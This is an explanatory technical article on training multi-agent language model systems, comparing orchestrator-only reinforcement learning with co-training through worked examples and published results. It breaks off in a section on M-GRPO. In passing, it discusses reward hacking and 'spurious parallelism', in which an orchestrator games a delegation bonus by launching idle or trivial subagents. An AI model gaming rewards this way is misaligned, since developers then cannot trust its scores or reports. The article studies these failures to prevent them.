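# Training the Orchestrator Alone or Co-Training Every Role in Multi-Agent Language Model Systems

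## The two designs and the terms needed to compare them

A multi-agent language model system divides one task among several running instances of a language model. In a widely used arrangement, one instance, the orchestrator, splits the task, hands the parts to other instances, the subagents, and writes the final answer from what they send back. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models orchestrate, also requires in its definition that the orchestrator create the subagents while it runs, choosing a role, tools and a model for each, and that the subagents be able to work at the same time. Other papers call the orchestrator the main agent, lead agent or planner, and call a subagent a worker.

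Developers can improve such a system by reinforcement learning. They let it attempt many tasks, score the results, and adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a system has several instances, they also have to decide which ones should learn. In orchestrator-only training, only the orchestrator's text produces weight updates. The subagents are frozen, meaning that their weights stay fixed. In co-training, both the orchestrator's text and the subagents' text produce updates. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used orchestrator-only training for the model described in *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses co-training with a method called M-GRPO, and *WIDESEEK-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system of the same name.

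### Call and return

An example question is "Which national park on New Zealand's South Island is the oldest?" It simplifies a question in Xu and colleagues' training data that asks for a table of all the country's national parks with their founding years, areas, islands and regional councils.

An orchestrator might split the question by region and write three briefs, each a set of instructions for one subagent. One brief covers Tasman, another Canterbury and the West Coast, and the third Otago and Southland. Each asks for the earliest national park in its region, with the founding year and a source. Each subagent starts in a fresh context (the text available to the model) that holds its brief and some standing instructions. It searches, opens pages, reasons about them, and writes a report. The subagents report Abel Tasman (1942), Arthur's Pass (1929) and Fiordland (1952). The orchestrator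 compares the dates and answers with Arthur's Pass. Hong and colleagues call this exchange a call-return protocol.

Harder questions take several rounds. Xu and colleagues allow the orchestrator ten turns, with up to ten parallel subagents in each, and it waits for all of a turn's subagents to finish before continuing.

The orchestrator receives only the subagent's final report. In the documentation of Prime Intellect, which makes training software, the main agent likewise delegates a task, the subagent runs in its own context, and only the final result returns. Xu and colleagues delete the reasoning from a subagent's last message before passing it to the orchestrator. Returning only the report is meant to keep pages of search results out of the orchestrator's context, where they degrade its later work. Parallel subagents also save time. On wide searches, the Kimi Team measured up to 4.5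 times lower latency than with a single agent, and the score for correct items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

Because of this isolation, the orchestrator cannot see the pages a date came from and has to judge a report largely by its contents. A subagent cannot see the wider question, so it has to guess when its brief is vague. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each brief therefore includes a bounded objective, the relevant evidence so far and the constraints still open, and each report lists findings, citations and remaining uncertainty.

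A model may not benefit from delegation unless it is trained for it. Wu and colleagues tested Ling-3-Flash on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web. It scored 59.0% without subagents and 58.0% with them. After their full training procedure, it scored 66.5% without subagents and 73.5% with them.

### From a score to an update

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the whole system, including every subagent's work. The outcome reward is a score for the rollout's final answer. Wu and colleagues use a separate language model to compare the final answer with a reference answer, and the reward is either 1 or 0. Xu and colleagues mostly score the cells of a table, so the reward can also fall between 0 and 1.

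A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since on an easy question nearly every attempt earns it. Training therefore uses an advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than other attempts at the same task. Some methods train a second network to predict the expected score and compare against that. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual starting point for work on multi-agent systems, does without the second network. It runs the same question several times and compares the rollouts with one another:

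A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

R is the reward of one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation come from the rewards of the whole group.

Suppose four rollouts of the national park question earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Hong and colleagues calculate the standard deviation by dividing by the number of rollouts. Dividing by one fewer would give advantages of about ±0.87.) A success gets a larger advantage when it is the only one in the group. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give one advantage of +1.73 and three of −0.58. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the network learns nothing from the question.

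The advantage then sets the direction and size of the update. In its simplest form, training minimises

loss = −A × (sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens the network wrote)

where tokens are the words and word fragments a model produces one at a time. A positive advantage makes the network more likely to write those tokens again, and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO also limits how strongly a single update can respond to a change in those probabilities.

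A transcript contains text that the network did not write, such as search results, and that text has to be left out of the sum. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the trainer feeds the whole transcript through the network but applies a mask so that only the network's own tokens count towards the loss. Without the mask, the update would also change the network's predictions of web pages, and unexpected text from the environment would cause large spikes in the gradients. The mask also matters for subagents' reports.

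### Four rollouts of one question

The rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 could come about as follows.

| Rollout | What happens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Otago and Southland subagent reports, falsely, that Fiordland became a national park in 1904. The orchestrator notices that the report cites no source, discards it, and answers Arthur's Pass. | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | The Canterbury and West Coast subagent finds the decisive fact: Arthur's Pass, 1929. The orchestrator ignores it and answers Abel Tasman. | 0 | −1 |
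| 3 | The Canterbury and West Coast subagent misdates Arthur's Pass to 1949. The orchestrator relies on the report and answers Abel Tasman. | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | All three reports are accurate, and the orchestrator uses them. | 1 | +1 |

Rollouts 1 and 2 are difficult cases because the subagent does good work but the final answer is wrong, or the reverse. Wu and colleagues build their method around these two cases. The Kimi Team give the same mismatch as a reason for freezing subagents, since some subagents may make mistakes when the final answer is correct or do good work when it is wrong.

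Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much of a result to attribute to each instance or action. The simplest rule is broadcast credit, which gives every instance in a rollout the same advantage. This rule gives the false Fiordland date +1 and the correct report on Arthur's Pass −1.

Orchestrator-only training excludes both reports from the update. The orchestrator gets +1 for the rollout in which it rejected a falsehood and −1 for the one in which it overlooked the answer, as a developer would want. Part of the problem remains, because the orchestrator's briefs in rollout 2 were good enough to turn up the decisive fact, but their tokens get −1 along with the bad final answer.

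### Whose tokens produce updates, and whose weights change

These two questions are distinct because a subagent need not be a separate network. One network can fill every role under different prompts (shared weights), or each role can have its own network (role-specific weights).

Every report appears in two transcripts, and its tokens are treated differently in each. In the subagent's transcript, the report is text the subagent wrote, so co-training can update on it. In the orchestrator's transcript, it is the result of a tool call, so the mask covers it as it would a web page. The reverse is true of a brief, which the orchestrator writes and the subagent reads. A developer can therefore train only the orchestrator by leaving the subagents' transcripts out of the training batch and keeping the mask on the orchestrator's. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes such a mask,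 which limits gradients to the orchestrator's own outputs and keeps text from outside as context.

An update on the orchestrator's tokens leaves the subagents unchanged if they are separate networks, but if one network plays both roles, the update changes the weights for both. If a developer then deploys the new weights in every role, the subagents may behave differently even though the loss included no subagent tokens.

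In a related case, *Recursive Language Models* (2025) uses imitation rather than reinforcement learning. It trains a small model, Qwen3-8B, on transcripts from a much larger one, focusing on the root role, which corresponds to the orchestrator. The paper argues that the calls below the root are essentially general-purpose requests, and that the main difficulty is learning to act as the root. That may well be right for short, simple calls, but the training still changes the small model's weights, whatever role it plays afterwards.

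The relevant systems fall into four cases. *E³-Orch* (2026) uses separate frozen workers. Its trainer updates only the orchestrator and treats the models and tools that carry out the subtasks as part of the environment. The Kimi Team take their frozen subagents from intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in its training. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) similarly starts a supervisor and its subagents from the same base model and trains only the supervisor. Hong and colleagues also start with one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they give each role its own copy on its own servers and train both, so the copies diverge. Xu and colleagues use a single 4-billion-parameter network for all roles throughout.

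| Case | Tokens that produce updates | Weights that change | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate frozen workers | The orchestrator's | The orchestrator's | *E³-Orch* |
| Frozen snapshot of the same model | The orchestrator's | The orchestrator's copy during training; the subagents' too if the developer later deploys the new weights in both roles | *Kimi K2.5* |
| Role-specific weights, all updated | Every role's, each updating its own network | Both networks, separately | M-GRPO (Hong and colleagues) |
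| Shared weights, all updated | Every role's, all updating one network | The one network, and so every role at once | WideSeek-R1 (Xu and colleagues) |

After training the orchestrator against a frozen snapshot of the model, the developer must choose whether the snapshot or the updated model will play the subagents at deployment. Wu and colleagues point out that using the updated model in both roles can create a mismatch, because the orchestrator learned to manage the snapshot and the updated model was never trained as a subagent. Keeping the snapshot for the subagents avoids this but requires serving two sets of weights.

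### Zhang's three training regimes

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the literature up to 4 May 2026. Its classification, the fullest published, divides training into three regimes.

- **Regime A** freezes the subagents and trains only the orchestrator. Zhang calls this the cheapest regime, the most common in practice and the safest for credit assignment, but it cannot improve the subagents' skill. Kimi K2.5 is here.
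- **Regime B** trains all roles together, with a shared baseline and an advantage for each agent. Everyone learns, but training is unstable without explicit normalisation. WideSeek-R1 is here.
- **Regime C** trains each role separately against a central critic, a network that estimates how well the system as a whole is doing. Zhang rates it the most expressive regime and the heaviest to engineer. M-GRPO is here.

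The split between A and the other two is the split between orchestrator-only training and co-training, and it matches the original papers. The finer placements match them less well. M-GRPO has no central critic, because Hong and colleagues compute group-relative advantages for each role with the formula above. WideSeek-R1 has no separate advantage for each agent, because Xu and colleagues broadcast one advantage to all of them. Zhang also lists the frozen subagents of Kimi K2.5 as a first stage, which suggests that a joint stage follows. The Kimi Team describes a progression from small subagents to larger ones, with no joint stage.

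The regimes also do not separate shared weights from role-specific ones. Regime C includes both M-GRPO, which trains two networks, and MATPO, in which one network plays both planner and worker. Knowing that a system belongs to regime C is therefore not enough to tell whether an update based on the orchestrator's outputs also changes the subagents.

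## Training an orchestrator against frozen subagents

Moonshot calls its version of orchestrator-only training Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). *Kimi K2.5* describes it for a model with about a trillion parameters, but the procedure doesn't depend on that size. AgentFlow and MAS-Orchestra, two research systems with 7-billion-parameter orchestrators, also freeze every other model. Their experiments address some questions that Moonshot's don't.

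### The training loop

The developer first chooses the model weights for the subagents. Moonshot used the intermediate checkpoints mentioned earlier. The subagents must already be able to search competently and write usable reports, because PARL does not train them.

An orchestrator learns little about delegation from questions it can easily answer alone, so Moonshot wrote synthetic prompts that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on reasoning steps and tool calls. Some require a wide search across many independent sources, and others require several lines of reasoning that are combined late. A third group imitates office work, such as analysing long documents or downloading many files. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel; Moonshot relies on tasks that are easier to complete when the work is split.

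For each prompt, the trainer runs several rollouts. The orchestrator can search, browse and run code itself. In Moonshot's evaluation set-up, it also has a tool that creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt, and another that sends a brief to a subagent by name. Moonshot's training software treats each subagent's work as a smaller rollout inside the main one, and can manage up to 100,000 agent tasks at a time.

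The trainer then treats the reports as observations and uses the mask described earlier to exclude all subagent tokens from the loss. This avoids computing updates on the subagents' text, but the subagents must still generate it in every rollout.

Last comes the update to the orchestrator. Moonshot's rule is slightly simpler than the GRPO formula given earlier:

A = R − mean

The trainer does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, so four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 get advantages of ±0.5 instead of ±1. It also compares each token's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that generated the rollout. If the two differ by too much, the token contributes nothing to the advantage-weighted part of the update, whatever the sign of its advantage. A separate penalty discourages drift from the old weights. According to *Kimi K2.5*,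 dropping these tokens was essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

The next round pairs the new orchestrator with the same subagents. Moonshot froze them to avoid the problem of assigning credit and because it expected joint training to be unstable.

Moonshot replaces the frozen model during training, starting the orchestrator with small subagents, which take less compute to run, and later moving to larger ones. *Kimi K2.5* gives efficiency as the reason but doesn't report the sizes or the timing of the switch. The subagents learn nothing at either stage, but the switch changes how the orchestrator should brief them. A small model may need a narrow question about one national park, while a larger one could take a whole region. The orchestrator probably has to relearn some of this after the switch.

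### Rewards for delegating and for finishing

The reward for a PARL rollout has three terms:

r_PARL = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The term r_perf scores the final result. The other two terms are bonuses: r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish rewards it for the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of these bonuses, and Moonshot lowers both weights to zero over the course of training.

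The bonus for creating subagents is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator ends up doing everything itself. A model trained extensively to work alone will often score better alone at first, because its early attempts at delegation are poor. If the reward depended only on the task result, training would then discourage delegation before the orchestrator had learned to do it well.

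The orchestrator can earn the bonus for launching subagents by creating many of them without dividing the task sensibly, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The finish term makes this less rewarding, because subagents with impossible or meaningless briefs tend not to complete them.

Suppose, for example, that λ₁ and λ₂ both start at 0.2 and that r_parallel is 1 whenever the orchestrator creates several subagents. These values are illustrative because *Kimi K2.5* does not report the weights or an exact formula for r_parallel.

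| Rollout | Early reward | Early advantage | Reward once both weights are zero | Advantage once both weights are zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator works alone, right answer | 1.0 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Three subagents, all finish, right answer | 1.4 | +0.65 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Three subagents, all finish, wrong answer | 0.4 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ten subagents, none finish, wrong answer | 0.2 | −0.55 | 0 | −0.5 |

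Early in training, the update favours successful delegation over solo success. By the end, it treats the two equally, so delegation is favoured only if it produces better answers.

The bonuses have their largest effect on questions that every rollout gets wrong. If the task result were the only reward, all four advantages would be zero. With the bonuses, if two rollouts use no subagents and fail, and the other two fail like those in the last two rows of the table, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.15. The rollout with three finished subtasks gets an advantage of +0.25, and even the one with ten idle subagents gets +0.05. Without the finish term, both would get +0.1, so training would not favor finished work over idle subagents.

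The finish term can reward pointless work. For example, ten subagents that each look up the capital of New Zealand would all finish. Moonshot addresses this by removing both bonuses before training ends.

A developer who logs only the task score could miss either failure. In serial collapse, the number of subagents per rollout falls to zero or one, while accuracy may keep rising. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page for the later K2.6 model, describes the collapse as handing the whole job to one subagent, so a count of one is as suspect as a count of zero. In spurious parallelism, the number of subagents and the total number of steps climb while accuracy stays flat. The finish rate may fall, but it will stay high if the orchestrator has learned to assign trivial briefs, and the developer will have to read a sample of the briefs to notice.

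The period after λ₁ and λ₂ reach zero is especially informative, because a sharp drop in the number of subagents then would show that the bonus was keeping it high. In Moonshot's published curves, training accuracy and average parallelism both rise gradually, as a developer would hope, but the curves do not include the finish rate.

### Critical steps

Moonshot also needed a measure of time that would not penalise parallel work. If a limit applied to the total number of steps, three subagents taking nine steps each would use up 27, even though they ran at once. Moonshot instead counts critical steps, the number of steps on the critical path. It divides a rollout into stages. In each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of parallel subagents, and the count is

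critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent)

For the question about the South Island's oldest national park, the Tasman subagent might need 6 steps, the Canterbury and West Coast subagent 9, and the Otago and Southland subagent 4. If the orchestrator uses one step to launch them and another afterwards to check a page itself, the first stage takes 1 + 9 = 10 critical steps and the second takes 1, so the rollout takes 11. Other plans for the same work compare as follows.

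| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Three briefs, one after another | (1 + 6) + (1 + 9) + (1 + 4) + 1 = 23 | 23 |
| Three briefs in parallel | (1 + 9) + 1 = 11 | 21 |
| As above, with the 4-step brief split into two of 2 steps | (1 + 9) + 1 = 11 | 21 |
| As above, with the 9-step brief split into 5 and 4 steps instead | (1 + 6) + 1 = 8 | 21 |

Splitting the longest brief saves three steps, but splitting the shortest saves none. Moonshot's blog post on *Kimi K2.5* likewise says that extra subtasks help only if they shorten the critical path. Moonshot limits critical steps in both training and evaluation, which pushes the orchestrator towards briefs of similar length.

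Counting critical steps does not limit total work. Ten more subagents of nine steps each would leave the count at 11 but add 90 steps of work. This fits Moonshot AI's pricing, which puts the cost of a swarm task at several times that of an ordinary agent task. A developer with a fixed budget would need a separate limit on total steps or tokens. The count also only approximates waiting time, because steps differ in duration.

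### What Moonshot measured

*Kimi K2.5* compares the model working alone with the same model running as a swarm.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| WideSearch (correct items in large tables) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The WideSearch figures are item-level F1 scores averaged over four runs. F1 combines the share of required items the system found with the share of its items that were correct. (The report's introduction gives the single-agent score as 72.8%.) After BrowseComp, the largest gains are on the in-house benchmark, but Moonshot designed its tasks to reward parallel work, so those gains are weaker evidence about ordinary use.

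The 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp is over a single agent that had no way to manage its context, and any task that overflowed the context window counted as a failure. With a simple method that discards the history once it grows too long, the single agent scored 74.9%, which reduces the swarm's advantage to 3.5 points.

The time savings are easier to attribute to parallel work. Moonshot measured how long each system took to reach a given WideSearch score, and the swarm's advantage grew as the target rose. To reach 30%, the single agent took about 1.8 units of time and the swarm about 0.6, making the swarm three times as fast. To reach 70%, the single agent took over 7 units and the swarm about 1.6, making the swarm 4.5 times as fast.

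These results don't measure the effect of freezing the subagents, because the report doesn't compare K2.5 with a version whose subagents were trained alongside the orchestrator. It also has no swarm result from before PARL, so the scores combine the benefits of training with those of having subagents at all. The results show that an orchestrator trained against frozen subagents can perform well, but not whether co-training would have worked better or worse.

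### AgentFlow: training only the planner

AgentFlow does include a before-and-after comparison. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds the system from four modules that take turns. The planner sets the next sub-goal and picks a tool, the executor runs the tool, and the verifier decides whether the system has enough to answer. If not, a shared memory records the result and the planner goes again. Otherwise, the generator writes the answer. All four modules start as the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and training updates only the planner.

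The planner has a narrower job than Moonshot's orchestrator. It chooses one action at a time and does not write the final answer. Because it launches no parallel subagents, the reward does not need to address serial collapse. Li and colleagues reward only the final result, which a language model grades as 1 or 0. The trainer assigns the same advantage to all of the planner's turns in a rollout, so a poor decision early in a successful rollout gets the same credit as a good one later.

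The experiment held the executor, verifier and generator fixed and changed only the planner. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks was as follows.

| Planner | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o, untrained for this system | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after imitating GPT-4o's transcripts | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning in the live system | 55.7% |

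Training the planner added 17.2 points with no change to the other modules. The small trained planner also beat the much larger GPT-4o by about 11 points. General planning ability seems to have mattered less here than experience with these particular tools and helpers. With training, Google searches fell from 66.2% to 10.9% of the planner's tool calls on medical questions, while Wikipedia searches rose from zero to 59.8%.

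Training the planner to imitate GPT-4o lowered performance by 19 points. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the training objective, which rewards matching GPT-4o's words whether or not the task succeeds and gives the planner no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. The result comes from one small model, but it is a reason not to treat copied transcripts as an easy substitute for live rollouts. *NEWTON* (2026) cites the drop as a reason to adopt AgentFlow's method for a planner that directs video generation.

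AgentFlow has no co-trained version either, so its experiments show how much a planner can gain from training with fixed helpers, but not how much the helpers could have gained from being trained too.

### MAS-Orchestra: writing the whole plan at once

In PARL and AgentFlow, the trained model sees results as they arrive and can change its plan. In *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, instead decides in one step which subagents to create, what to ask them and how to connect them. A fixed program then carries out this plan. The orchestrator never sees the subagents' reports, so in the national park example it could not reject a false date for Fiordland, though its plan could include another subagent to check the dates.

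Training is simpler because each rollout contains a single decision by the orchestrator, so there is no need to assign credit across turns. The orchestrator is trained with GRPO and receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The frozen subagents run on a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, at its low reasoning setting. One reasons step by step, one stages a debate, one criticises and revises its own work, and one searches the web.

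| Benchmark | Best subagent alone | Trained orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 62.08% | 66.25% |
| AIME 2025 | 57.50% | 61.25% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 64.14% | 65.21% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 46.44% | 49.00% |
| BrowseComp+ (hard web research) | 8.56% | 11.00% |

The gains are small, about 1 to 4 points, and on GPQA a method that searches for a good design without training an orchestrator scored slightly higher, at 65.43%. An untrained GPT-5 used as the orchestrator did worse than the best single subagent on every benchmark. As with AgentFlow, a small model trained in its own system beat a stronger model without that training.

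The orchestrator also learned different behaviour on different benchmarks. For mathematics and science, Ke and colleagues allowed it at most one subagent, and within 20 training steps it was handing over every task whole, mostly to the debating or self-revising subagent. Its gain there came from choosing a good subagent, not from dividing the task. On the web research questions, where it could use any number of subagents, it learned to run three or four searches in parallel and combine the results.

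Serial collapse appeared in one side experiment. When the orchestrator started from a reasoning model, its plans shrank during training until single-subagent plans dominated. It tended to solve the problem itself and then delegate to one simple subagent, even though the subagent ran on a stronger model. An orchestrator that started from an ordinary instruction-following model settled mostly on three subagents. Neither orchestrator received a bonus for creating subagents, so serial collapse is not inevitable without one, but a developer who starts from a reasoning model has more reason to include it.

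Ke and colleagues also varied the strength of the subagents. With 7-billion-parameter subagents, trained orchestration beat a single agent on most of their synthetic tasks, except those that required a strict sequence of steps. With the 120-billion-parameter model as subagent, the advantage largely disappeared, except on tasks with planted false information. This matters for Moonshot's move from small subagents to large ones, because an orchestrator that learned to divide work finely for weak subagents may keep doing so when strong ones no longer need it, unless the later stage of training is long enough to correct this.

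### Which weights should play the subagents at deployment

The developer faces a similar issue once training ends, in the choice between the old frozen copies and the updated model as subagents.

Keeping the old copies of the subagents preserves the conditions in which the orchestrator learned. Its briefs suit the subagents' abilities, and its habits of trusting or checking their reports reflect their actual error rates. But this requires an extra set of weights, which means a second 7-billion-parameter model for AgentFlow and would mean a second 1.04-trillion-parameter model for K2.5.

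Using the updated model as both orchestrator and subagent is simpler, but the updates rewarded good work as an orchestrator and could make the model a better or worse subagent. It might search better, since the orchestrator also searched during training. It might also write shorter reports or leave work unfinished that it would once have delegated. If the subagent makes fewer errors, the orchestrator will spend steps on unnecessary checks. If the errors become more frequent or harder to spot, the orchestrator will trust reports that it should question.

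Moonshot seems to have taken the simpler course of using the final model in both roles. A caption in *Kimi K2.5* describes the subagents in its tests as "K2.5-based", which fits the final model but could also mean an earlier copy. Moonshot released only the final checkpoint, so a swarm run entirely on the public weights uses the updated model in both roles. If the tests did use the final model, the benchmark scores suggest that any mismatch with the frozen subagents from training was tolerable, but Moonshot did not report a comparison with those older subagents.

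The published evidence on how much a mismatch hurts performance is indirect. Ke and colleagues trained their orchestrator with subagents at low reasoning effort, then tested it with the same subagents at higher effort. Accuracy did not improve, because the longer reasoning more often overran the context limit. The single agent had the same problem, so the orchestrator's training was not the only cause. Even so, an apparent upgrade can break an assumption elsewhere in the system.

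Their benchmark tests may point to a larger drop in performance. They connected ToolOrchestra, another trained orchestrator, to their own subagents, which may differ from those it was trained with. It scored 23.33% on AIME 2024, while the most basic subagent scored 50.00% alone. The unfamiliar subagents may explain the gap, but ToolOrchestra also works differently and may be weaker at mathematics.

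A developer can test whether a trained orchestrator transfers to new subagents in a particular system by running it on the same tasks with both the old and new subagents, under the same step limits. If the scores match, the same orchestrator weights will work with both. This check takes little compute compared with training and is worth repeating whenever someone replaces the subagents' model.

### What Moonshot has disclosed about later models

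K2.5 is the only Kimi model for which Moonshot has described PARL in technical detail. For its successors, less evidence is available with each release.

Moonshot AI released K2.6 in April 2026. The launch announcement, *Kimi K2.6*, presents its swarm as an extension of the K2.5 preview, now with up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. On the K2.6 help page, Moonshot credits PARL with extending the model to multi-agent work, and compares the method to a football team whose players stay frozen while only the coach learns. The page lists the same three reward terms and the same fading of the bonuses. It makes clear that the approach carried over, but gives no new training details.

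The sources are less consistent for K3, which followed in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a newer help page, names K3 as the model now behind the product and still describes PARL with frozen subagents. But part of the page was clearly written about an older model. It gives the same BrowseComp result as the earlier help page, a rise from 15.9% with a single agent to 33.3% with a swarm, while Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports 90.4% for K3 with no context management. The description of the training method may be just as old.

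The announcement mentions a gravitational-wave analysis that used more than 20 subagents at once, but not how K3 learned to direct them. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), refers to reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks, which fits orchestrator-only training, co-training or a mixture. The help page is therefore reasonable but weak evidence that K3's subagents stayed frozen.

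Moonshot does not appear to have said anything about how it trained K3.1 to run a swarm. Readers can't infer the training method from the product's name or interface, since Moonshot could switch to co-training without changing either.

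## Updating every role on the shared outcome

Co-training includes the subagents' transcripts in the update, which orchestrator-only training leaves out. The developer then has to decide whether the roles share a network, what reward each subagent gets, how much weight a rollout with ten subagents should have relative to one with three, and how to fit rollouts of such different sizes into a training batch. WideSeek-R1, M-GRPO and LEAD-RL (the method that Wu and colleagues used on Ling-3-Flash) differ on these choices.

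### One network or one per role

The training framework *UnityMAS-O* (2026) uses a mapping from roles to models to set which roles share a model. All roles can share one model, each role can have its own, or related roles can share a model while others stay separate. Giving each role its own model leaves the most room for specialisation but takes more memory and compute.

WideSeek-R1, LEAD-RL and MATPO each use one network for every role. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced MATPO in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* for a planner that sends web searches to workers. They chose a shared network partly because separate networks for the orchestrator and each of K workers would require K + 1 inference engines during training, while a shared network needs one and runs on standard software. They also wanted to know whether a model benefits from practice in several roles. Using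 one model in both roles can cause the mismatch described earlier if the developer trains it only as an orchestrator. Wu and colleagues avoid this by updating both roles together.

Hong and colleagues argue for training a separate network for each role. An orchestrator that plans and a subagent that browses see different inputs and do different work, so a single network may specialise in neither. Their method, M-GRPO, trains the two networks on separate clusters of 32 GPUs each, twice the hardware used in the single-agent comparison. No gradients pass between the clusters. The orchestrator's server writes its rewards to a shared database, and the subagent's server reads them to calculate its own.

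Two experiments with small models favour giving each role its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model, over sharing one between roles. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a searcher and an answer-writer based on Qwen3-8B did slightly better with a shared adapter early in training, but separate adapters overtook it and kept extending their lead. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements on mathematics and coding, with three workflows and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Separate adapters learned faster in nearly every matched pair of runs and reached a higher peak in most. However, each setting had only one training run, and the agents had no tools. Part of the gap came from how the trainer weighted long and short outputs, which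 a developer can change without separating the adapters.

### Credit for two difficult reports

We can check any rule for rewarding subagents against two reports from the four-rollout example. In rollout 1, a subagent reported the false Fiordland date, but the orchestrator discarded it and answered correctly. In rollout 2, a subagent reported the correct Arthur's Pass date, but the orchestrator ignored it and answered wrongly. Training should make reports like the first less likely and reports like the second more likely.

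The table shows four rules applied to them. One comes from RAO, a method designed for a shared network whose subagents can launch their own subagents (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive Agent Optimization*).

| Rule | Method | False Fiordland report | Correct Arthur's Pass report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the team's advantage | WideSeek-R1, MATPO | +1 | −1 |
| Team result combined with a grade for the report | M-GRPO | −0.79 (reward 0.5) | −0.43 (reward 0.6) |
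| Grade for the subagent's own task only | RAO | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Team's advantage, unless a judge's label contradicts it | LEAD-RL | 0 | 0 |

The signs can be compared across rows, but the sizes cannot because the methods scale their updates differently. The M-GRPO advantages are calculated on the assumption that each rollout has three subagents and that every report the example does not describe as wrong gets full marks.

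### Broadcasting one advantage

Xu and colleagues use broadcast credit, so every instance in a rollout shares one advantage. For an answer in a valid format, the reward is

R = item F1 + 0.1 for the format + 0.05 for using the browser − up to 0.1 for excessive length

An answer in an invalid format receives zero reward. The small reward terms have no effect when every rollout of a question receives the same amount from them, because the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward.

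They chose broadcast credit because they expected more complex credit assignment to invite reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. A judgment of whether a report was "useful" is easier to manipulate than a program's comparison of a finished table with a known answer.

MATPO also broadcasts. Its reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus up to 0.1 for successful tool calls, with the orchestrator's success rate and the subagents' average rate each counting for half of the second part. Mo and colleagues derive the rule from the standard policy gradient. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of everything in it, including the orchestrator's text, the subagents' text and the tool results. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the tool results drop out because they do not depend on the network's weights.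 That leaves

gradient = average over rollouts of R × (gradient of the log-probability of the orchestrator's tokens + gradient of the log-probability of the subagents' tokens)

The same R multiplies both terms. On this view, the +1 for the false Fiordland report is noise that should average out if false reports lower the chance of a correct answer.

Training on the shared outcome can take many rollouts to discourage false reports. Suppose half of all rollouts contain a false report, and the system answers correctly in 40% of those and 60% of the rest. Overall success is 50%, so each rollout's advantage is about +1 or −1, while the average advantage of rollouts with a false report is only −0.2. It takes about 25 such rollouts for the size of that average to match its standard error.

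The correction also depends on the orchestrator sometimes accepting false reports. If it caught every one, success would no longer depend on whether reports were false, false reports would receive zero credit on average, and training would stop discouraging them. Broadcasting therefore teaches the subagents less about accuracy as the orchestrator gets better at checking. Mo and colleagues found that MATPO's orchestrator was still misled in some cases, where it noticed a problem in a report but dropped its objection and searched in the wrong direction. They suspect that presenting reports as user messages made the model more inclined to comply.

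Under a broadcast reward, subagents are scored on a question they may never have seen. Developers can address this by including the user's original question in the subagent's prompt, which raised accuracy substantially in MATPO.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their shared reward cannot distinguish a bad plan from bad execution. They broadcast this reward to every transcript, except that when the final answer has a valid format, the trainer leaves out any transcript that exceeded its context or turn limit. A subagent that never finished therefore gets no credit for the team's success. The false Fiordland report would pass this filter because that subagent finished normally.

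### Grading the subagent's own work

M-GRPO gives each subagent a composite reward:

R_sub = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × final correctness + 0.5 × expert score

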